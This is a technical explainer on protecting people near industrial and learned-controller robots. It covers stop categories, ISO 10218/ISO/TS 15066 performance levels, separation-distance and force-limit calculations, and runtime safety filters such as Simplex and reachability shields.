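# Interpretability and Fail-Safes as Safety Measures for Robots That Work Near People

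## Robots near people and the two kinds of safeguard

Robots that work near people include unfenced factory arms, self-driving warehouse carts and, in small numbers so far, humanoids. Engineers and researchers propose two kinds of safeguard for the people around them. Fail-safe mechanisms stop, slow or limit the robot whatever its control software is doing. Interpretability and explanation methods are meant to show what that software is doing and why. Fail-safes have decades of engineering practice and international standards behind them. Interpretability for robots is much newer, and interest in it has grown because more robots now run on software that nobody wrote rule by rule.

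### The machines and how they injure people

Industrial arms that weld or stack have traditionally worked inside a fenced cell that keeps people out. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, pointed out that the maker of such a cell only has to show that the isolation works, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot itself is safe.

Robot arms in shared workspaces can't use that shortcut. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, calls these applications "collaborative" in its *Technical Manual*, meaning they are designed for direct interaction with workers. Mobile robots navigate a site on their own, sometimes with an arm mounted on top. Humanoids are the newest type, and the heaviest weigh close to 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The report described humanoids from the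 Oregon company Agility working in an auto-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage, so some humanoids still rely on physical barriers. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology.

Most obviously, a robot can hurt someone by hitting them, as when an arm swings into a worker or a mobile robot drives into one. It can also crush a person against another surface. In one accident that OSHA describes, a worker entered a material-handling cell during automatic operation, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post. A gripper can fail and drop its load, a leaking hydraulic line can let the arm come down on a person, and a humanoid can fall over. Even a small, harmless-looking arm that lifts only 3 kg may be doing a very dangerous job.

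A robot can injure someone even when nothing is broken. In another of OSHA's cases, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. This triggered the signal to resume, and the arm continued along its programmed path and struck the worker.

A robot arm bolted to a workbench might pick metal brackets out of a tray and hand them to a worker, who screws them onto a housing. The arm could hit the worker's face as it reaches over, trap a finger against the bench, let go too early and drop the bracket on the worker's foot, or present the bracket sharp edge first.

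### From a programmed path to a learned controller

A conventional version of this arm repeats a series of positions, which a programmer records by moving it through the motion with a handheld control unit. The brackets therefore have to lie in the same places in the tray, and the worker has to collect each one at the same point. OSHA calls such motion predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, but warns that a complex program may contain rare movements that still surprise people.

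A learned controller, or policy, is software that turns sensor readings into robot motion. Developers train it from data or by trial and error instead of writing it rule by rule. One prominent kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large controller that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions.

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the processing of an instruction such as "pass me the short bracket" into three stages. First, neural networks turn the camera image, the instruction, and the arm's state, such as its joint angles and how far the gripper is open, into lists of numbers. A larger network then combines these numbers. In most recent systems, developers have already trained this network on images and text, so it brings general knowledge about what brackets look like and what "short" means. Finally,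 an action stage converts the result into movement. Some models divide each movement into small steps and pick one, much as a language model picks its next word. Others start from random noise and refine it over several passes into a smooth trajectory. Many vision-language-action models output a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, before they process a new image.

Chunks matter for safety because the worker keeps moving while the robot carries one out. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a target can go out of date before the robot reaches it, and that designers must decide when a new observation should replace a sequence already under way. If the worker leans forward just after the camera takes its image, the arm may finish a reach into the space where the worker's head now is.

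The Journal's report in Mint calls traditional industrial robots "deterministic" and the new ones "probabilistic". These labels are useful shorthand but can mislead, because engineers can run many neural networks so that identical inputs always give identical outputs. The new robots are hard to predict because their inputs never repeat exactly, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it will output for the next one.

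This disrupts the normal first step in robot safety work, which is listing the hazards. In OSHA's procedure, assessors write down every task that people do around the robot and the hazards of each task. For each hazard, they estimate how severe the injury could be, how often the worker is exposed, and whether the worker could get out of the way. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (2021) traces the same expectation to ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks, which holds that the specification should cover all situations that might break the requirements. Covering them all is laborious but possible when the robot follows a fixed path.

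In 2014, Eder and colleagues pointed out that the draft specification for collaborative robots assumed experts could predict and counter every hazardous condition before deployment. That assumption fails for a robot that learns new tasks from a worker's demonstrations. A safe demonstration also does not guarantee that the robot's version will be safe. In a pendulum-swinging experiment they cite, the robot learned a hand motion quite different from the human's because its hand and grip were different, so a safety assessment of the demonstration might not have applied to the robot's motion.

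A VLA that a company trains once and then freezes is a milder case, since the software does not change on the job. The scenes and instructions still change, though, and Gao and colleagues warn that a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body differs from the conditions of learning. A robot that recognises a new cup, or a bracket with a film of oil on it, may still not grip it properly. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes more generally that learning-based control methods often lack formal guarantees.

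Engineers can still list the kinds of harm a robot arm could cause, because an arm of known reach, weight and speed can only strike, crush or drop things in so many ways. They can no longer write down in advance which motion the arm will make, towards whom, or what it will be holding. A cap on speed or force requires knowing only the kinds of harm, but keeping the arm from handing someone a bracket sharp edge first requires some understanding of these circumstances.

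### Fail-safes and how engineers grade them

A fail-safe is a mechanism that brings the robot to a safe state when it detects a fault or hazard. A robot is in a safe state when engineers judge that it poses no unacceptable risk. For a robot arm on a bench, that usually means standing still with its power off.

Choosing a safe state takes some thought even for simple machines. IFA (2017), the occupational safety institute of the German accident insurers, warns that a power failure can endanger the safe state of a machine that is holding up a load. The standard its guide explains therefore proposes separate protective functions for when power is available and when it is not. If the handover arm's gripper opens when the power fails, the bracket falls, and a two-legged humanoid that loses power may fall over.

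A safety function is a protective action whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as holding the arm below a set speed while a hand is within reach. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), known as ISO 13849-1, grades the reliability of safety functions in five performance levels (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). IFA explains that designers find the level a function needs by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether the person is in the danger zone often (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long periods, and whether the person could still avoid the accident. The worker at the bench is there all shift, which calls for a higher performance level.

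PL d is the level that matters most for robots. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives its range as between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. For an arm that runs 2,000 hours a year, the chance that the safety function fails dangerously is less than 1 in 500 per year. Such a failure removes the protection, but it injures someone only if the arm also makes a harmful movement while the protection is gone. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires PL d for one of its two classes of robot and the less demanding PL b for the other.

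Engineers calculate these rates largely from hardware. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the inputs, including how much of the circuit is duplicated, how long the parts last before they fail dangerously, what share of those failures the self-tests catch, and how well the design resists a single cause that would disable both copies. For a contactor (a heavy-duty electrical switch), the calculation starts from the number of switching cycles the contactor survives.

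A neural network does not wear out, so it offers no such starting point. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) does derive an hourly failure rate for a camera-based system that predicts where a person will be. But a low failure rate is not enough to achieve a performance level, because ISO 13849-1 also requires a suitable architecture and measures against software faults, among other things.

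A more basic limit is that the grade applies to the function as specified. IFA stresses that safety controls reduce risk only if the designers defined the function correctly. A speed limit chosen for a gripper with rounded fingers can work as specified, at PL d, and still be too high for a gripper holding a sharp bracket.

### Interpretability and explanation

Interpretability and fail-safes are different safeguards, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Interpretability is the study of a learned controller's internal workings to find what it represents and what causes its actions. For example, a researcher might look for a pattern of activity inside a robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model that tracks the position of a worker's hand, then alter that pattern and check whether the robot's arm reaches somewhere else.

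An explanation is an account of the robot's behaviour that a person receives in words, signals or readable motion. It could be a lamp that turns green just before the gripper opens, or a sentence in a log that an investigator reads after an accident. Eder and colleagues suggested that people would expect a robot with a head and eyes to look towards a source of danger, as a human co-worker would.

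An explanation can be clear but wrong. The lamp may run on a separate program with no access to what the VLA is computing, and if so, it will sometimes be green when the gripper stays shut. Even a correct finding about the network's internals doesn't help a worker who has half a second to move a hand. Xu and colleagues group interpretability with safety in their list of five open challenges for VLAs, so it is not yet a finished tool that manufacturers can add to a robot.

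### A task controller and a safety controller

A robot that works near people usually has two controllers. The task controller, which on the handover arm is the VLA, proposes motion. A separate safety controller reads safety-rated sensors, such as a scanner that measures the distance to the worker, and can slow or stop the arm whatever motion the task controller proposes. The safety controller contains no model of brackets or instructions.

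ISO allows the safety-related parts to be separate from the machine's control system or an integral part of it. Where the two share software, IFA requires that safety signals always keep priority. For example, it forbids linking them to other signals with a logical OR, which would let the arm move whenever either controller allowed it. For robots with AI components, *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* recommends that emergency stopping and the limits on speed, force and distance stay available independently of any AI without a safety rating.

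A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes any that could lead to an unsafe state. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) describes two safety layers for heavy wheeled robots. The first switches off the neural network when performance falls below a threshold and hands over to an adaptive controller without one. The second monitors the robot whichever controller is active.

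Some companies now want the two sides to exchange more information. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia told the Journal, in the report that Mint carried, that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Richer information could let a robot keep working where a simpler system would stop it. The added communication also gives engineers more connections to check, because a fault in the task controller might reach the safety controller through any of them.

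### Two claims

The layout assumes that a safety layer can protect people even if no one understands the controller beneath it. This applies the old argument for fences to electronics: if the arm cannot move fast enough to hurt a nearby hand, the reasons behind the VLA's output do not matter.

The claim would fail if people got hurt while the robot stayed within its limits, as could happen with the handover arm. *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* lists four established protective methods: stopping when a person enters the workspace, letting the person guide the arm by hand, slowing as the person gets closer, and capping force. All four govern how the arm moves or pushes, but none by itself checks which way round the bracket is. The claim would also fail where stopping does harm, or where the safety layer depends on learned software with its own weaknesses. *SHIELD*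 (2025), which deals with humanoids whose walking controllers are "black boxes", argues that learned backup controllers, outside their training conditions, are as unpredictable as the controllers they replace.

The other claim is that understanding the controller adds protection beyond the safety layer. Suppose an engineer discovered that the VLA opens the gripper when it detects a glove of a certain colour, whether or not the hand has closed on the bracket. A speed limit would not have revealed this, and the engineer could retrain the model before anyone stood at the bench. But the discovery protects someone only if it leads to a repair, a refusal to deploy, a timely stop or a worker who moves out of the way. It also has to improve safety more than the same effort would have in ordinary testing, or than simply running the arm more slowly.

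## Stopping, slowing and limiting force

Engineers can calculate how early a robot has to stop, or how slowly it has to move, without knowing anything about the software that steers it. They need a few measurable quantities, such as the arm's stopping time, its moving mass and the speed at which a person might walk into its path. Protective functions based on these quantities would stop the handover arm if a passer-by came too close, slow it down as the worker leaned in, and keep its pressure light if it touched the worker's hand.

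### Stop categories, emergency stops and enabling devices

Engineers sort stops into three categories according to what happens to the motors' power. In a category 0 stop, the control system cuts power immediately, and mechanical brakes bring the arm to rest. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the arm, and the system cuts power only after the arm has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the motors brake the arm and then stay powered to hold it in place.

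Category 0 still works when the electronics that drive the motors are faulty, but nothing controls the arm's path as it slows. Category 1 keeps the arm under control while it brakes, as long as those electronics work. Category 2 lets the arm resume immediately, which suits a worker who reaches into the workspace every few seconds. Because the arm stays powered, it can also start moving by mistake, so a safety controller has to monitor the stopped arm and cut the power if it moves.

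A stop command from ordinary software isn't a safety function, even if the arm obeys it every time. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) built a test workspace with a KUKA arm and a depth camera. Their control software could trigger only a category 2 stop, and they acknowledged that it had no safety rating. The same caution applies to a VLA that has learned to pause when a hand appears in the camera image.

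A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by hitting a red button. A protective stop is normally automatic, for example when someone walks through a light curtain (a row of light beams that acts as an electronic fence). IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets a default performance level (PL) of d for the protective stop and c, one grade lower, for the emergency stop.

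That ranking makes sense given how people use the two stops. Workers rely on the protective stop all day without thinking about it. The red emergency stop button is a backup that helps only if somebody notices the danger and presses it in time, which is unlikely when the gripper is already closing on a finger. The 2025 edition also calls for a "normal stop" that halts the robot without dropping its load, for occasions such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, one purpose of the normal stop is to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine shutdowns.

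Programmers and engineers sometimes have to stand next to a moving arm with the usual safeguards suspended. They then hold an enabling device, typically a three-position switch on the handheld control unit, and the arm can move only while they keep the switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard triggers a protective stop, because a frightened person may do either. The standard also requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 mm per second. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* adds that the switch between manual and automatic operation should lock in each position, for instance with a removable key. An engineer testing a newly trained VLA at the bench needs the same protection.

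### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring means slowing or stopping the robot so that it can always halt before it reaches a person. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe doing this with external observer systems that engineers build into the workspace. In a common arrangement, a scanner monitors two zones. The robot slows when somebody enters the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one.

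The size of these zones comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on collaborative robots that ISO published in 2016. Svarny and colleagues set it out as follows:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The protective separation distance, S_p, is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. For example, a robot arm might move at 1.0 m/s, take 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop, and travel 0.15 m while braking. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers assume when no sensor measures the person's speed.

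| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a body part can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | depends on the sensor |
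| Z_d | Uncertainty in the measured position of the person | depends on the sensor |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | usually tiny |

The first three terms add up to 0.89 m, not counting the sensor terms. Most of this distance is the person's own movement. Slowing the arm still shortens it considerably, because a slower arm stops sooner and gives the person less time to approach. If the same arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 s, and the sum falls to about 0.49 m.

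Svarny and colleagues calculated that their KUKA arm, moving at 1 m/s, had to stay 1.17 m from a person because it took 0.43 s to stop. Their camera tracked points such as the nose and wrists, so they added allowances for the parts of the body and the robot that stick out beyond those points. This raised the required distance between nose and gripper to 1.28 m.

The calculated separation distance depends heavily on the stopping figures used. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 m, before adding the sensor terms, for a UR10e arm with a maximum speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 0.05 m. These figures are hard to reconcile, since an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 0.25 m. Using 0.25 m as the stopping distance would increase the separation distance to about 0.44 m.

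Better tracking can let a robot work closer to people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that continuously calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops. These methods let the robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, as long as the system always knows where the person is. An arm that must stay 0.2 m away still cannot hand someone a bracket.

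### Power and force limiting

For the handover, engineers can use power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below limits set for each body part. The limits also depend on whether the body part can recoil. ISO calls a contact "transient" if it can, as when the robot's arm bumps a worker's shoulder, and "quasi-static" if the robot can clamp the body part against something, such as a finger against the bench.

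Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the permitted speed from a simple model of a collision. The robot is a moving mass, the body part is a mass at rest, and the soft tissue between them is a spring. When they collide, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed. By then the spring has absorbed an amount of energy equal to ½μv², where v is the relative speed before impact and μ is the "reduced mass":

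μ = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal and solving for speed gives the limit:

v = F / √(μk)

The robot mass here is an effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 defines as the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An arm with 18 kg of moving parts carrying a 1 kg bracket therefore has an effective mass of 10 kg.

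Suppose this arm bumps the worker's chest. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest: a force limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 40 kg. The 140 N limit is for quasi-static contact, and the limit for transient contact is twice that, 280 N. The reduced mass of the arm and chest is 10 × 40 / 50 = 8 kg. The permitted speed is therefore 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s.

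This is a relative speed. If the worker leans towards the arm at 0.2 m/s, the arm itself may move at only 0.43 m/s.

Engineers also have to respect a pressure limit, which can be stricter than the force limit if the contact area is small. Svarny and colleagues used 240 N per square centimetre for a transient contact with the chest. If the arm touches the chest over one square centimetre, this caps the force at 240 N rather than 280 N, and the permitted speed in the example drops to about 0.54 m/s. Rounded and padded surfaces spread the force, so the arm can move faster, up to the speed the force limit allows.

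Engineers have to limit the speed before contact because there is no time to react afterwards. In the chest example, the modelled force peaks about 0.03 s after first touch. In a simulation by Svarny and colleagues, a joint moving at moderate speed took 0.38 s to brake to a stop. Detecting a collision and stopping can still prevent prolonged pushing, but it comes too late to reduce the first peak much.

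The limits are stricter if the worker's chest could be trapped against a wall. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses the same pair of force limits, applying 280 N to the first half second of a clamping contact and 140 N after that, and then takes the lower of the two resulting speeds. With 140 N, the formula gives about 0.31 m/s for the example.

Zanella and colleagues argue that this is still not quite right for clamping, because the formula assumes that the body part can recoil. They recommend treating a clamped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's mass. The chest is heavy compared with the robot, so the permitted speed falls only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.28 m/s. The change is much larger for light body parts, such as a forearm lying on the bench under the gripper. The specification gives the forearm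 an effective mass of 2 kg, so for a 10 kg robot the ordinary formula permits about 2.4 times the speed that the clamped version does.

The robot's effective mass changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the impact, so any single value for it is an approximation. Zanella and colleagues report that estimating it as half the moving mass is often too cautious, but in some postures this underestimates the mass and allows the robot to move too fast.

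Svarny and colleagues read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding a moving robot from touching a person's head, so their test combined force limiting with separation monitoring. In the setup that finished the task fastest, the arm slowed from 1 m/s to 0.42 m/s when any tracked part of the upper body came near, and stopped only when the head came within about 0.6 m, plus allowances for body size. Setups that also stopped for a hand or an elbow took longer. The test used a mock task, one arm and a camera without a safety rating, but it shows how much productivity depends on detecting which part of the body is close.

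### Where the pain limits come from

The force limits are based largely on experiments at the University of Mainz. According to Zanella and colleagues, researchers there pressed 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, reports that the tests used a small plunger and slow, steady pressure. Before these experiments, the insurers' research institute had set provisional limits from a search of the injury literature.

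Limits based on pain leave a safety margin, because people generally feel pain before they are injured. DGUV distinguishes the pain threshold from the onset of injury, which it describes as swelling or a minor bruise. A limit can be based on either, depending on the collision risk in the application.

The Mainz tests did not involve impacts. The higher limits for transient contact are the slow-pressure values multiplied by a factor of at least two, based on separate evidence that tissue tolerates brief loads better. DGUV later funded impact tests with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation to check these estimated factors. ISO noted in 2016 that it expected the values to change.

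Zanella and colleagues found that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 copied the methods and limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged into an annex to its second part. The chest example therefore has the same result under both documents. The limits still describe healthy adults, and they give an engineer little guidance on a child or a frail older person who meets a robot outside a factory.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

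ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that install the robots. IBF Solutions reports that the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. A company that follows them can now presume it meets the safety requirements they cover in the EU's Machinery Directive.

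The old edition required PL d, with an architecture that tolerates a single fault, for all safety functions. The new one lists individual functions, each with its own default level, and a designer can deviate from that level only after a more thorough risk assessment. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 required safety functions in Part 1, compared with just a few in 2011. She works for the robot maker Universal Robots and led the group that revised the standard. She writes that most of the new requirements spell out what careful readers could already infer from the old text.

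Class I covers industrial robots so weak that they pose no significant hazard by themselves, and it usually requires only PL b. ANSI notes that Part 1 specifies a test of maximum force for this class. All other industrial robots belong to Class II, which IBF Solutions expects to include the vast majority.

The new edition also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. A speed limit is a number stored in a controller, so anyone who can change that number over a network can remove the protection.

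The biggest change for force-limited robots under the 2025 edition is that, as Zanella and colleagues explain, engineers can design and validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot. Manufacturers had long sold "collaborative robots", and some buyers assumed that such a robot was safe for any job. The US trade group RIA (2018) had already warned in a report on test methods that nobody should consider a force-limited robot safe "out of the box".

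Nelson Shea defines an application as the combination of the gripper or tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpieces. This definition is hard to apply to a VLA, because people can redirect it with a sentence. If the worker at the bench asks for a scraper instead of a bracket, the workpiece has changed, and arguably the application has too. The installer must have either assessed the scraper too or made sure that the arm cannot pick it up.

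ISO (2025) also excludes service robots, consumer products and any site where the public has access. It covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform but not the hazards from the platform driving around. Walking humanoids pose a further problem because they may fall when they stop.

### What the limits guarantee for a learned controller

Suppose glare on the bench causes the VLA to swing the arm sideways towards a colleague walking past. If the scanner detects the colleague at the required distance and the brakes work as specified, the arm stops before it reaches them. The safety controller doesn't wait for the VLA to finish its planned sequence of movements. If the arm instead bumps the worker's chest at a speed that the force-limiting formula allows, the peak force stays within the limit, whatever caused the movement.

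These guarantees hold only if engineers choose the right worst case. Svarny and colleagues quote ISO/TS 15066 as calling for worst-case values over the whole application. If the robot follows a programmed path, engineers can run the program to measure the longest stopping distance and see which parts of a person's body the arm could hit. But a VLA might extend the arm fully, raise it to head height or pick up something heavy, so the worst case has to include everything the arm can physically do.

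Engineers can reduce this uncertainty with more safety functions. For example, a monitored position limit could keep the gripper below shoulder height, so engineers would not have to assume that the controller does so. The remaining uncertainty means the robot has to move more slowly. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that companies typically set one constant speed to suit the most restrictive collision possible at the workplace, and it proposes learned person detection to relax that limit. A 60 cm reach takes about two seconds at 0.31 m/s and 0.6 s at 1 m/s.

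### Where the protection fails

Sharp objects are the clearest problem. If the edge of a bracket touches the worker's chest over a tenth of a square centimetre, the pressure limit allows only 24 N, and the permitted speed in the example falls to about 5 cm per second. Hardly any factory would accept a robot that slow. The limits also come from tests with a plunger that pressed on the skin, so they are of little use for judging an edge that slices across it. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea asked whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is an acceptable collaborative application. Covering the blade or keeping people away would be more convincing than a lower force limit, but neither works if the controller can choose which object to pick up.

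Stopping can also fail to help someone who is already trapped. After a category 0 stop, the brakes lock the arm in place, so a hand caught underneath stays caught. Engineers therefore try to remove places where the arm could clamp someone, for instance by leaving more space between the gripper and the bench. They also need to give workers a way to move an unpowered arm by hand.

Separation monitoring works only for people whom the sensors detect. The robot's own arm can block a camera's view of a person's wrist, which Svarny and colleagues list as a weakness of their system. A scanner at ankle height may not detect someone who leans over the bench. The formula also assumes that people walk, so it allows for only 0.64 m of movement during the 0.4 s that the arm in the example needs to react and stop. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in that time.

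A safety function can work as designed and still fail to protect people if the risk assessment behind it is wrong. If engineers set the speed for a 1 kg bracket and the VLA picks up a 5 kg casting, the effective mass of the arm rises from 10 to 14 kg. The permitted speed for a chest contact then falls from 0.63 to 0.55 m/s, but the safety controller keeps enforcing the old limit. The heavier load may also lengthen the stopping distance. In OSHA's case of the worker who cleaned a sensor's reflector, the fault was also in how the signal was used, because a restored light beam should not have been enough to restart the machine. The 2025 edition revises the requirements for restarting and resetting.

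Finally, people can switch off or work around a safeguard. Someone might tape down an enabling switch, or shrink a scanner's zone because the arm keeps stopping for passers-by. People are more tempted to do this when the safeguard wastes more of their time, so manufacturers have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to avoid unnecessary stops.

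## Checking a learned controller's actions before they are carried out

A robot that relies on fixed limits has to move slowly enough that even its worst possible action would be safe, although most of its movements are harmless. A safety filter lets the robot work faster by checking each action separately. It allows an action only if the robot would still have a verified way to stay safe afterwards, which for the handover arm usually means braking to a standstill. Engineers have to verify the filter and the braking, but not the VLA's neural network, which would be much harder.

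Some filters switch to a simpler controller when an action fails the check. Others always keep a complete stopping manoeuvre ready, and some change the action just enough to make it safe.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture is the oldest of these designs. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

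The safe controller does not need to be able to do the job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this separating capability from authority. On the handover arm, the VLA can find and grip a bracket, while the safe controller may only be able to brake.

The switching rule is the difficult part, and engineers have to design it for each use. If the monitor switches too late, the arm may be moving too fast for the brakes to help. If it switches too early, the safe controller runs most of the time and the worker gets few brackets. One solution is reachability analysis, which calculates every state a machine could reach within a given time. In the driving version, the monitor switches when the area the car could reach overlaps with an obstacle or with the area another car could reach.

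Traditionally, engineers had to prove in advance that the backup controller was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

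Another drawback of the traditional design is that the backup controller never hands control back after taking over. On the bench, a single passer-by could leave the arm idle until somebody restarted it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the neural network and a way to retrain the network after it proposes something unsafe. The paper applies this to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. However, retraining during use means the software is no longer exactly what engineers tested before deployment.

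### Planning a stop before every movement

The second design keeps a stopping manoeuvre ready and checks it against every position a person could reach. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a filter, which they call a shield, for a robot arm whose controller learned by trial and error. The controller chose a new intermediate position for the arm's joints about five times per second. The shield ran 250 times per second, and each of its cycles worked roughly as follows:

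1. The shield planned the next 4 ms of the intended movement, followed by a braking manoeuvre that ended in a full stop.
2. It calculated all the space the arm could sweep through before it stopped, and all the space the person could reach in that time.
3. If the two never overlapped, the arm carried out the 4 ms of movement. Otherwise, it carried out the last braking manoeuvre that had passed the check.

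The proof of safety is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and it moves for another 4 ms only if a verified stop will still be available afterwards. A verified stop is therefore always available, however bad the controller's choices are. The same shield on the handover arm could interrupt a VLA's chunk of actions within milliseconds if a separate sensor tracked the worker quickly enough.

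Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation. A human figure replayed a motion-capture recording of a person walking up to a worktable and using a wrench. The researchers varied the figure's position by up to 0.2 m and its start time by up to a second. The arm had to reach random positions. It had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it, and it reached the goal about 65% of the time either way. In another 10% of the shielded episodes, the figure walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers counted as a safe collision.

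In a second test, the person blocked the direct path to the goal. The unshielded arm still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the goal. The shielded arm learned to go around the person. Collisions ended an episode, so the shield also gave the controller more chances to learn. The test used only one recorded movement, and the figure could not react to the robot as a real worker would.

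Frequent braking can annoy people and strain the hardware. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) measured how often it happened in a similar simulation with recorded human movements. The shield intervened in 2.5% of the controller's steps, or about ten times in a full 400-step episode. They then checked each action over its whole duration before the arm started it, and replaced actions that would probably trigger the shield with either a random action that passed the check or a safe one close to the original. Both methods cut interventions to about 0.25% of steps, with little or no loss in performance.

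Penalising the controller for interventions worked less well. In a simpler benchmark, a small penalty made no difference, while one ten times larger made the controller avoid interventions but do worse at its task. The team also ran its controllers on a real arm, but showed this only in a video, without measurements.

*Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks, has a mode that allows handovers by slowing the robot to 5 mm per second before any contact instead of stopping it. At that speed, the robot would take ten seconds to move the last 5 cm.

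*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a less restrictive shield from the same group. It permits contact but limits the arm's energy, and the limit depends on whether the arm could trap the body part against something. For a sharp edge against a hand, the framework allows 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it could be trapped. At the effective mass of 4.3 kg that the researchers calculated for their arm in one test, these energies correspond to speeds of about 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

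The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated how far the arm would have got along its path with each safety method, compared with an arm that never slowed down:

| Method | Share of the path completed (blunt gripper) |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
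| Always move at 0.25 m/s or less | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% |
| Allow contact within energy limits | 92.6% |

With sharp grippers, the last figure was still 92.5%. This is encouraging for the bracket problem, because engineers could assume the arm is always holding something sharp and lose very little time. When a person worked beside the real arm, it completed 93.7% of its path, compared with 55.9% for the method that stops before contact. In separate tests with a force-measuring device, no contact exceeded its limit. However, the arm followed a fixed pick-and-place path, so the study did not test the shield with a learned controller. The limits for sharp contact also assume that human skin behaves like the animal tissue used in injury experiments.

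These proofs hold only if a sensor measures the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, the arm follows its planned path within a known tolerance, and the person moves no faster than an assumed speed. That speed was 2 m/s in the 2022 study and 1.6 m/s in the later framework, and a startled worker may jerk a hand away faster than that. The framework that allows contact also assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, which is questionable when a worker is reaching for a bracket.

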